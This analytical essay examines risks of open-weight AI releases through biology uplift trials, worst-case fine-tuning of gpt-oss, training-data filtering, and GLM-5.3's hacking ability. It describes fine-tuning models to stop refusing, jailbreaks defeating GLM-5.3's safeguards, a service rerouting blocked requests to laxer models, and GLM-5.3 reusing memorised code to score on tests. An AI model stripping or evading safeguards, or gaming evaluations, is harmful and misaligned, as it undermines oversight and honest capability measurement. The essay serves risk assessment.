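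AI did not help on one of the eight sets of problems, where the internet group scored 58.2% and the AI group 53.4%. For that set, the researchers gave every participant the published paper on which the problem was based. Zhang and colleagues suspect that participants who had the paper no longer needed help finding the right information. If so, much of the benefit on the other sets came from the models finding and selecting information for people who didn't know where to look. The evidence for this is weak, because the participants' instructions accidentally left out a required passage and the models sometimes refused to help.

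On most tests, the best models also did better alone than novices did with their help. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while novices using AI scored 25.3%. The novices asked poor questions, ignored good answers or changed them. An attacker who learned to use the models well might therefore gain more than these novices did, at least on work that consists of answering questions.

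### Why benchmarks and trials disagree

Benchmarks can overstate how much a model would help because they involve no laboratory or materials. An expert has also written each question and included the details that matter, whereas a novice may not know which details to describe, or even that something has gone wrong. A mistake that lowers the model's score by one point may set a novice back a week. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, calls getting information from a model "one small step" towards an attack.

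Researchers who design such tests have known for years about the objection that materials and equipment are the bottleneck. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which measures knowledge relevant to weapons, replies that this bottleneck may not last and that some knowledge helps people get past it anyway. This is a good reason to measure what models know, but a score of 60% on a virology test doesn't mean a 60% chance of success in a laboratory. It isn't even a reliable sign that a novice would do better with the model's help.

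Trials can also underestimate how much models help people, partly because the models tested are old by the time the results appear. Participants in the 2025 trial also had only four hours of general training in how to use AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. More practice might have helped, though Hong and colleagues found that heavier users did no better than lighter users at the easiest core task.

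The choice of participants matters at least as much. Novices often can't tell good advice from bad, but people with basic university training in biology can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that such people may gain more from AI than novices do. They are also more likely to complete the practical work. A test of novices alone could therefore miss the people a model helps most.

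Some features of the trial made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and the participants didn't have to work in secret or combine the separate tasks into one working process. These conditions raised everyone's chance of success, with or without AI, so the completion rates are a poor estimate of what an attacker could achieve. It is less clear how the conditions affected the difference between the groups. A model might have helped more if participants had needed to set up a laboratory, or not at all if they couldn't have obtained the materials.

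Smaller studies don't settle the disagreement. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists several. A randomised exercise with 15 teams in 2024 found no significant benefit from adding a model to web search. In 2025, a laboratory pilot with five people in each group found a trend in favour of AI but was too small to be conclusive, and an Anthropic laboratory study with eight participants found no evidence of uplift. Anthropic later reported a 2.53-fold uplift for Claude Opus 4 in another trial. Zhang and colleagues note that this result contributed to the company's decision to put the model under stricter safeguards. The studies used different models, tasks and participants, so averaging their results would mean little.

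### Trials take longer than releases

The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR. The developers released four new frontier models while it was running. Companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using faster tests for each model in between.

That proposal depends on being able to correct mistakes, and the METR post acknowledges that it doesn't work when a release can't be reversed, as with open weights. In the 2025 trial, nearly eight months passed between the first session and publication. An open-weight developer who waited that long would release a model well behind its rivals, while one who didn't wait would have to rely on experiments with other models.

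Newer models have continued to do well on benchmarks. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that OpenAI's latest model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, excluding questions it refused to answer, compared with 21.6% for experts. Its score was about three percentage points higher than the previous version's, and it did worse than earlier models on two other biology tests, so SecureBio found no distinct step change in biological ability. The model was hosted, but its scores are evidence of what downloadable models may later be able to do.

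The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the virology test measures relevant knowledge rather than the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. The Beam model's results cover only 107 of the test's 279 questions because the rest require images.

Rodriguez and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that future studies with more advanced models could find greater uplift. The trial reported by Hong and colleagues tested models that are now more than a year old. A developer publishing a stronger model today can cite that trial as evidence that laboratory work is difficult in general, but the trial didn't measure how much the new model reduces that difficulty.

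### What people have tried to do

Experiments with volunteers can't show who would attempt misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) provides some evidence from the company's customers between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five cases of work that could have supported the development of biological weapons, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*. Anthropic did not disclose the institutions, countries or techniques involved.

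The people in several of the cases seem to have had far more training than the novices in the trials. One request concerned a grant application for research that could have made a virus more dangerous. The application described the researchers as civilians, but Anthropic linked the work to a military research institute, and its safety classifier blocked the request. In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments. Anthropic's classifiers kept this person from using its more capable models, and the company judged that the weaker ones had given only limited uplift, mainly in data analysis and study design.

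The disclosure shows that people with scientific training and access to laboratories want to use AI for research with dangerous applications. The need for tacit knowledge is a smaller obstacle for them than for novices, and the 2025 trial provides little evidence of how much AI would help them. According to METR's post, trials with expert teams would be much harder to run, partly because experts are harder to recruit and success in original research is harder to define.

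The published accounts don't show that anybody made a weapon or came closer to making one because of Claude. They don't show that these users intended to make one either, since the same research can help scientists develop vaccines and recognise dangerous natural strains. Anthropic had no comparison group, so its estimate of limited uplift is a judgement rather than a measurement. The company also has an interest in showing that its monitoring works.

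The five cases also can't be used to calculate how common such attempts are, because Anthropic chose them for being notable and novel and could report only what it had detected. The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* quotes the company's description of a broader search, which gives some sense of proportion. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

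Some details of the grant case support the argument for open release. The user reached Claude through an intermediary service that automatically sent rejected requests to other models with looser safeguards. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the service's operator returned with new identities. Hosted access therefore made misuse less convenient but didn't reliably prevent it. In the case of the researcher planning experiments, however, Anthropic's controls did limit which models the person could use, and a developer can't impose such a limit on someone who has downloaded the weights.

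Anthropic said its 2025 models had been well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but it could not give the same assurance about its current models.

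## Testing what a released model can be turned into

The volunteers in those trials used models much as the developers had built them. But someone who downloads the weights can change the model, so a developer deciding whether to publish them also needs to know how dangerous a modified version could be.

### The published version sets a minimum

Let $C(m)$ be the score of a model $m$ on some harmful task. Let $M$ be the published model, and let $V(M, a)$ be every version that an actor with resources $a$ (money, skill, data, tools and time) could make from it. The developer needs to know the highest score in that set:

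$$C^*(a) = \max_{m \in V(M,a)} C(m).$$

Leaving the model unmodified takes no resources, so $M$ is always in the set, and $C^*(a)$ is never below $C(M)$. A test of the published model therefore gives a lower bound on $C^*(a)$, but it can't show whether $C^*(a)$ is equal to $C(M)$ or far higher.

The score can rise because fine-tuning stops the model refusing, which uncovers abilities it already had, or because more training or better tools give it new ones. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, show how much refusals can hide. They gave OpenAI's gpt-oss long written questions about creating biological threats. The published version scored zero because it refused to answer, so its score did not measure its knowledge. After further training, it beat the experts' score of about 20%.

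Wallace and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI, criticise other open-weight developers for estimating harm from how often the published model refuses unsafe requests. Some evaluators do not test malicious fine-tuning because they assume that malicious users lack expertise in developing language models. That assumption is safe only if no expert shares a modified version that others can use. People have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Modified open-weight image models have also become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

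In worst-case testing, the developer tries to turn its own model into the most dangerous version it can. The result is only a lower bound on how dangerous the model can be made, because no developer can try everything. The developer can compensate by using testers with more money and skill than the attackers it worries about. If those testers fail, attackers with fewer resources will probably fail too, at least until methods improve.

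### What OpenAI tried with gpt-oss

OpenAI released two gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger has 117 billion weights and runs on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes. OpenAI could hardly claim that attackers would be unable to get this hardware, so it had to show that the model didn't have the capabilities they would need.

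Wallace and colleagues tested the larger model. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of at least $1 million. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could do extensive further training on a finished one. To simulate this attacker, the researchers used OpenAI's most effective training methods.

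They first made a version that almost never refused unsafe requests, and found that it could keep its general abilities. This shows that the model's refusals would not hold against a skilled attacker. OpenAI had not claimed that they would, and the rest of the study examined what the model could do once the refusals were gone.

For biology, the researchers trained the model to answer questions using a web browser and to find mistakes in laboratory procedures, the skill where it had trailed experts the most. They compared the trained model with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

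| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Explaining failures in 52 procedures not available online | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

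The fine-tuned model fell short of human experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for that. SecureBio ran four more tests, on which the model did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. So the finding that gpt-oss stayed below o3 in biology comes from OpenAI's own tests, not SecureBio's.

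The researchers fine-tuned only gpt-oss, not the other open-weight models they compared it with, which probably exaggerated its lead. On most tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as the published gpt-oss did without a browser. The researchers concluded that the release might add a little to the biological capability of open-weight models but would not advance it substantially. This is reassuring about gpt-oss but less so about the other models, since nobody had measured how dangerous they could become with the same training.

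In cybersecurity, the extra training helped very little. The researchers used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player finds a hidden piece of text by breaking into a deliberately vulnerable program. On professional-level challenges kept out of the training, the model improved by less than the margin of error. No version of gpt-oss beat o3 on any cybersecurity test. In five simulated networks, where an attack takes several steps, every model scored zero unless the researchers supplied hints.

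Wallace and colleagues attribute the difference between the two fields to what training could change in each. Most of the improvement in biology came from ending refusals and adding the browser. The published model had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, and even after training, 74% of the time it didn't try to use the browser. It failed mainly because of general faults, such as managing its time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches, which further training on hacking did little to correct.

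Repeated attempts might have helped more. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. They thought a well-resourced attacker could make that many when using private machines to search publicly available code for flaws, but that needing so many would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. The same model could therefore be adequate for the first kind of attack and too weak for the second.

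### From the results to the release

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the company's "High" level in either field. In biology, a model at that level gives novices enough extra help to create known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision to release the model. They don't present the tests as sufficient on their own, because the company also considers who might attack, how, and what safeguards are available.

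The capability claim depends on gpt-oss being generally no better than o3 and on o3 being below High. If OpenAI had misjudged o3, it would probably have misjudged gpt-oss as well. Even if gpt-oss was no better than o3 on average, it could have been better at the bottleneck, where an advantage would matter most.

OpenAI was also fairly close to its own limit. Less than three weeks before gpt-oss, it had launched another closed model, ChatGPT Agent, which it treated as High in biology.

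Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why they might have underestimated the worst case. Their training sets were small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws. They gave the model only basic tools, and an attacker might gain more by restoring material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They tested only two fields this way, leaving out AI self-improvement because they judged the model to be far below the High level there. Still, the study is much better evidence than a refusal score. OpenAI also obtained outside advice on its method, and the model card has a section on the recommendations OpenAI did not adopt.

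The study also covers only one model, as of August 2025. Its cybersecurity result is weak evidence about an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3, whose developer warned a year later that it was very good at exploiting flaws.

OpenAI later reused the result for gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models it fine-tuned from gpt-oss to classify content. In its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, the company reasons that the earlier worst-case estimates still apply because it added no biological or cybersecurity data. This reasoning is mostly sound, because anything an attacker can make from gpt-oss-safeguard, they could also make from gpt-oss by first repeating OpenAI's extra training. The new release therefore raises the worst case only if that extra training saves the attacker something valuable. But the argument carries over any error in the original estimates and doesn't account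 for better methods discovered since.

### What Thinking Machines Lab published

The closest successor to OpenAI's study is the work that Thinking Machines Lab did before releasing Inkling in July 2026. The company says it ran a fine-tuning study to draw out the model's worst-case capabilities. FAR.AI, one of its four outside testers, looked for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

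Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that the company tested versions of the model with refusals suppressed to estimate what it could do without safeguards. The company used the same approach for Inkling-Small two weeks later. Both the first card and the *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) conclude that the model tested posed no risk of "material uplift" beyond what open-weight models already provided.

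A reader can't check that conclusion from the model cards, because neither gives any scores for weapons or hacking. Both do give scores for how the finished models handle harmful requests. On one such test, StrongREJECT, Inkling scored 98.6% and the five other open-weight models in the comparison scored between 98.5% and 99.8%, so the test barely distinguishes them. These scores may be useful to a business building a chatbot, but a reader can learn almost nothing from them about a version that someone has retrained to comply.

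Suppressing refusals is also a weaker test than OpenAI's specialised training, because it can uncover abilities a model already has but doesn't show what a determined attacker could add. The difference was modest for gpt-oss, where most of the gain in biology came from ending refusals and adding a browser, but it could be larger for other models.

### Leaving the knowledge out

If a developer can't stop people retraining a model, it can try to make sure that the model has no dangerous knowledge to uncover. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, researchers prefer to do this during the first and longest stage of training, because a language model acquires most of its knowledge then and removing it afterwards has proved difficult.

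O'Brien and colleagues tested the idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They filtered out text related to biological threats, trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on what remained, then tried to teach the models what they had missed. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities from the filtering. Bengio and colleagues cite the resistance result as a tenfold advantage over defences added later.

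A filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt or let the model look it up. Filtering therefore protects better against an attacker who can't find the right documents than against one who has them but needs help understanding them. India's chief economic adviser and Dario Amodei were worried about the second kind of attacker.

The amount of retraining in the experiment was also small by the standards of OpenAI's imagined attacker. Training takes roughly six computing operations per weight per token, so the longest test needed about

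$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^{9}) \times (3 \times 10^{8}) \approx 1.2 \times 10^{19}$$

operations. A budget of $1 million would buy thousands of times as much. An attacker might run out of suitable text or expertise first, but the experiment doesn't show that filtering would withstand a well-funded effort. It also involved small models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* leaves open whether larger models, or those that learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering.

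That paper shares five authors with *Deep Ignorance*, but it reports the method's drawbacks as well as its benefits. It reports that the filtering added less than 1% to the computation used in training but discarded many harmless documents. Across several studies, removing a whole field of science or engineering gave lasting protection, but removing a niche topic or a general tendency, such as toxicity, did not. Hacking is a particular problem because attacking a system and defending it require much of the same knowledge.

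The effect of filtering training data depends on the details. For gpt-oss, OpenAI removed some hazardous material and roughly halved the share of several biological datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. They trained both models to stop refusing and found that gpt-oss was no worse at biology than its general ability would suggest, so halving the data apparently had no measurable effect. As a possible consolation, the researchers suggested that an attacker might not gain much by putting the data back.

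### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on genomes instead of text. Its developers left out of the training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. They hoped this would make the model poor at work on dangerous viruses but still useful for the rest of biology.

Other researchers later tested this by fine-tuning Evo 2 on sequences from 110 harmful viruses that infect humans. The model partially recovered the worrying abilities, according to *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI. GovAI concludes that leaving out data slows adversaries down but doesn't block them, at least when both the data and the weights are public.

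Fine-tuning recovered only part of the missing capability, and improving how a model handles viral sequences is still a long way from making a working virus. But the developers' exclusion of viral training data was among the broadest anyone has tried, and a comparatively small amount of public data weakened its effect. The claim that Evo 2 "was not trained on human viruses" is now true only of the version its developers published, not the fine-tuned one.

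Retraining a genome model used to require time and experience in computational biology, which itself provided some protection. GovAI argues that AI coding assistants are lowering that requirement. If so, how hard a safeguard is to undo depends partly on other companies' products, so a developer can't measure this once and rely on the result.

In *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, Thinking Machines Lab treats three questions as unsettled: whether filtering reduces dangerous uplift, what a model can still learn from the data that passes the filter, and whether anyone can develop safeguards that last through later training. It notes that outsiders who can fine-tune the model can answer the first by direct measurement.

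### Ten small steps

OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab both asked whether a release would add much to what open-weight models could already do. A few figures show how far the baseline can drift, as Bengio and colleagues warned, when developers judge each release against the last. Suppose that ten models appear in turn, each 5% more capable than the last at a harmful task, and that developers regard 5% as immaterial. Every model passes. Yet the tenth is more capable than the original by

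$$1.05^{10} - 1 \approx 0.63,$$

or 63%.

Here is the same sequence starting from a score of 40, with an invented danger level of 60.

| Release | Score | Points above the previous release | Total increase since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40.0 | – | – |
| First | 42.0 | 2.0 | 5% |
| Fifth | 51.1 | 2.4 | 28% |
| Eighth | 59.1 | 2.8 | 48% |
| Ninth | 62.1 | 3.0 | 55% |
| Tenth | 65.2 | 3.1 | 63% |

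The ninth release crosses the danger level with a gain of only three points. Wallace and colleagues report that some of their tests have margins of error several points wide, so a developer could honestly find no significant difference between any release and the one before it. They advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, so that a series of releases doesn't gradually reach a dangerous level.

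The open-weight models that a new release is compared against can change within weeks. Thinking Machines Lab published Inkling on 15 July and Inkling-Small on 30 July, and judged each against the open-weight models already available, which by the second date included Inkling. Inkling-Small has less than a third as many weights and needs much less memory, yet it scored higher on several general tests, including 80.2% against 77.6% on a set of programming problems called SWE-bench Verified. This doesn't show that Inkling-Small was more dangerous, but it does show that a model can be easier to run and retrain without being less capable. Test scores alone don't measure how easy a model is to run or retrain.

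A fixed baseline prevents the drift. If developers had compared every model in the table with the starting point and allowed a total increase of 20%, the fourth release would have failed. The fourth model's developer could reasonably object that the third was already public, so withholding the fourth would deny attackers very little. That objection is correct, but it would apply equally to the fifth and sixth releases, so developers need an absolute limit as well.

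The limit has to be set below the danger level, because once the ninth model is public, withholding the tenth achieves little. The limit also has to stay fixed. If it is defined as how much more a model helps novices than existing tools do, it will move as those tools improve, so the developer should state the date of the tools used for comparison.

### What a developer should have to state

A claim about what others can make from a model should include the actor, budget, time and testing method, as well as the margin between the worst result and the one that would have stopped the release. Neither developer has published all of this in the documents compared here.

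| | The gpt-oss study | The Inkling model card |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Technically expert, with strong infrastructure and specialised data | Not stated |
| Budget | At least $1 million of computing | Not stated |
| Time | Not stated | Not stated |
| Method | Specialised training in two fields, with results | Internal and outside tests, and versions with refusals suppressed, without results |
| Margin | Mostly below o3, which was below High by an unstated amount | No "material uplift" over open-weight models |

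Zhang proposes describing the attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. He wants developers to specify these before they test, as medical researchers register their plans before a trial. Otherwise, if a team with $5 million gets alarming results from a model, the developer can decide afterwards that only attackers with $50,000 matter.

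Testers should report how the score changed as they spent more, because the final score alone doesn't show whether it was still rising. Suppose a model scores 40 after $10,000 of further training, 50 after $100,000 and 60 after $1 million, and the developer's limit is 65. The model passes, but each tenfold increase in spending added ten points, so on the same trend it would reach the limit at about $3.2 million. If the score had stopped rising at $100,000, the pass would be far more convincing.

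The margin is also better measured in money than in points, because money can be compared with attackers' budgets. Only the first group to do the work has to spend that much, though, since others may be able to download the result.

Margins may become harder to establish as models improve. Zhang quotes Anthropic's admission that, for its closed model Claude Opus 4.6, clearly ruling out the next danger level "may soon be difficult or impossible". An open-weight developer in the same position would need a wider margin because it could not rely on monitoring, yet margins are shrinking.

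An adequate claim might read: "A team of five experienced engineers spent $3 million and six months retraining this model, using the best methods known in December 2026. Its score on our virology test rose from 40 to 52. We would have withheld the weights at 60, and we estimate that reaching that score would cost about $19 million." These figures are invented, and the $19 million estimate assumes that each tenfold increase in spending adds ten points. Another team could refute this claim by reaching 60 for $500,000, but nobody could refute a statement that only says misuse would be hard.

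## How long a difficulty lasts, and what a delay buys

The third premise of the case for release is that misuse will stay hard for as long as the weights circulate. The fullest test so far comes from cybersecurity. In April 2026 one company withheld a model because it was so good at breaking into software, and in August another company published the weights of a model that did about as well at this.

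### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

An exploit is a program that uses a flaw in other software, for example to run an attacker's commands on someone else's computer. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company didn't put the model on general sale, but through Project Glasswing it gave access to organisations that maintain widely used software, such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

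Less than five months later, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 after its two-week delay. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared the model with Mythos Preview. One comparison used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026).

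On a test Anthropic designed, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of 100 tasks. Its predecessor GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded. Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* that Mythos Preview scored 6%, while two other open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored zero.

These counts are so small that chance alone would often produce a gap of six successes in 410 attempts, so ExploitBench can't show which model is better. A model with a true success rate of 3% would still fail all 100 of Anthropic's tasks about one time in 20. The results are therefore stronger evidence that GLM-5.3 roughly matches Mythos Preview at this work than that older models can't do it at all.

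Anthropic also had researchers work with the model. In one session, GLM-5.3 found previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into a working exploit in a day, with less than an hour of human attention. In another, a researcher gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, and it built a working exploit in eight hours. This took 20 minutes of the researcher's time and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices for hosted access. Neither session shows what a novice could do. An exploit for known flaws also works only on machines whose owners haven't updated them, but owners have less time to update if an exploit costs only $20.

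*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes another reason test scores can mislead. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model made some use of code it remembered from training. ExploitBench uses known flaws in open-source software, so memory may have raised scores there too. But Irregular had seen closed models do the same, and memory doesn't explain how GLM-5.3 found previously unknown flaws.

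### Two readings of one model

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, published its own assessment on 17 September. It called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet, but placed it about four months behind the US frontier. This finding is nearly the same as Anthropic's, though it sounds much less alarming because CAISI compared GLM-5.3 with the US frontier, which had advanced since Anthropic's comparison model, Mythos Preview, was announced in April. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, a little over four months after Mythos Preview. Anthropic said its findings broadly matched CAISI's, according to Kumari.

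CAISI also measured more kinds of work, using four benchmarks. ilSoftware's *Anthropic: modello cinese GLM-5.3 come Claude Mythos ma più pericoloso* gives GLM-5.3's scores on three of them: 40.4% on SEC-Bench Pro, 9.4% on ExploitGym and 7.7% on OSS-Fuzz. CAISI combines such results using a statistical model that estimates each task's difficulty and each AI model's ability. On the scale it used for Kimi K3 in July, a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a model's chance from 10% to about 53%. A combined score can hide an exceptional ability at one step.

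Writing an exploit is only part of an intrusion, and GLM-5.3 did less well on longer attacks. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the model completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. GLM-5.3's result was still the best Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

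In a joint British and American test in July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) set Kimi K3 to attack a simulated company network. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best US models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts. But no one was defending the network, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the designers had deliberately left a route to the goal. A model that succeeds in this test could attack a small, badly defended company, but might fail against a bank.

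Anthropic has an interest in finding GLM-5.3 dangerous, because it sells competing closed models and the result helps justify its decision to withhold Mythos Preview. CAISI doesn't sell models, so its agreement makes the finding about capability more credible.

Anthropic's comparison of safeguards is less informative. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but never succeeded against safeguarded Claude models. The 100% figure comes from altering a copy of the weights, which nobody outside Anthropic can do with Claude. To that extent, the comparison only reflects the difference between open weights and hosted access.

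Z.ai defended its approach at the launch in August. Baptista and Chen report that the company described several layers of protection, including systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work. It argued that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, not only to customers chosen by closed-model companies. The argument about small teams is serious, but the screening systems protect only Z.ai's hosted service. When Irregular's results appeared in October, Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times.

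Anthropic and Irregular ran their tests in isolated or simulated environments. Their results are evidence of what GLM-5.3 can do, but they can't show how often criminals have used it since August.

### What makes misuse easier after release

Z.ai's account of how it made GLM-5.3 suggests that older weights can become easier to misuse, which the release of a new model wouldn't show by itself. According to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*, Z.ai kept the same base model as GLM-5.2 and raised the ExploitBench score from 24.4% to 54.4% through further training alone. The UK AISI / CAISI test supports the starting figure, as it gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24%. The benchmark gives credit for partial progress, so these scores are much higher than the 12% of attempts in which GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit.

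People had been able to download GLM-5.2 since June, so another group with Z.ai's skill, data and computing power could presumably have made a similar improvement to it. Few attackers have those resources, but the example makes it less reassuring that further training barely improved gpt-oss's hacking in OpenAI's study. A developer who judged GLM-5.2 only by its June scores would have badly underestimated how much someone could improve it by August.

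A user can also get more from the same weights by letting the model work for longer. Lyptus Research measured how long a hacking task, timed by human experts, a model can complete half the time. With a budget of two million tokens, OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.3 Codex managed tasks of 3.1 hours. With ten million tokens it managed 10.5 hours, as The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports. Lyptus also found that this measure has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. The larger budget was therefore worth

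$$5.7 \times \log_2\left(\frac{10.5}{3.1}\right) \approx 10$$

months of progress. An open-weight model might gain less, and at some point further spending will stop helping. Still, a developer who tests a model on a small budget may be measuring the budget as much as the model.

Better tools around a model have a similar effect, and people can attach new tools to weights they downloaded long ago. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports a claim by the security company Aisle that its system of AI agents outperformed Mythos in several tests. Aisle sells that system, so the claim needs independent confirmation.

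Removing safeguards is already cheap. ilSoftware reports that Anthropic's researchers used about 2,200 hours of processor time and $4,400 of tokens to make their altered GLM-5.3, and estimated that an experienced group would need about 600 hours. If a processor costs $3 an hour to rent, Anthropic's version cost about $11,000, and the experienced group would pay $1,800 for processor time. The second tier of attacker on RAND's scale, one proficient person with up to $10,000, could probably afford that. Most people don't need to pay anything, because several developers published altered versions within days of the model's launch.

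Running the full model is a bigger obstacle. Tom's Hardware points out that an altered GLM-5.3 needs enormous computing power to work at a useful speed. However, GLM-5.3-Flash, which has a smaller set of weights, built the $20 exploit. If smaller models become able to do the same work as the full model, this obstacle will shrink even if hardware prices don't fall.

Attackers share know-how and services as well as models. The security researcher Joshua Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, describes a criminal economy in which brokers sell access to companies' networks and marketplaces sell cyber-weapons. He argues that no single task holds most of this economy back, and that a model criminals can run privately could help them with many tasks at once. If he is right, the bottleneck claim is weak in cybersecurity, because a criminal who can't do one step can often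 buy it. A weaker model that anyone can download may then do more harm than a stronger one that its developer withholds.

### How far behind open weights are

The open-weight lag is the time between a capability appearing in the best closed model and in a downloadable one. It roughly indicates how long a closed developer's restraint can keep a capability out of general circulation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026. It performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on narrow hacking tasks and about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on simulated networks. That makes the lag four to seven months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index from the research organisation Epoch AI and finds a longer lag for the newer GLM-5.3.

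| Estimate | Open-weight models | Lag in cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, for Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research | Open models in general, before GLM-5.3 | 5.7 months |

The two estimates for GLM-5.3 differ by more than they seem to. Barry's figure, counted back from August, puts the model level with closed models from January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Anthropic's tests put it level with Mythos Preview and ahead of Opus 4.6. Both could be right if GLM-5.3 is unusually good at writing exploits and less impressive at other hacking tasks. The lag on the skill attackers most need matters more to a release decision than the average lag across hacking skills.

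A lag in months also doesn't show how large the gap in ability is. AISI says Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing. Just after such a jump, a model four months behind is much weaker than the best models, but when progress is slow it might be only slightly weaker. The estimates also cover only a few past releases, and the next lag depends partly on whether a handful of Chinese companies keep publishing their best weights. DeepSeek has since said it may not.

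The largest limit is that the most capable models are not available to everyone. Kumari notes that CAISI's comparison included American models available only to vetted users. A criminal who could not pass a company's vetting could not use those models, or could use them only with safeguards. For that person, the four-month gap did not apply, and GLM-5.3 may have been the most capable model he could run without supervision.

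### What defenders did with the time

Anthropic's decision kept Mythos Preview's abilities from most attackers for four to five months, assuming nobody stole the weights and no earlier open-weight model matched it. Even if defenders had done nothing, that would have meant several months with fewer attacks. The larger hope was that defenders would use the time to repair software.

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Most seem to have been real. Build Fast with AI's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that outside security firms checked a sample of 1,752 findings from open-source projects and confirmed 90.6%. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser.

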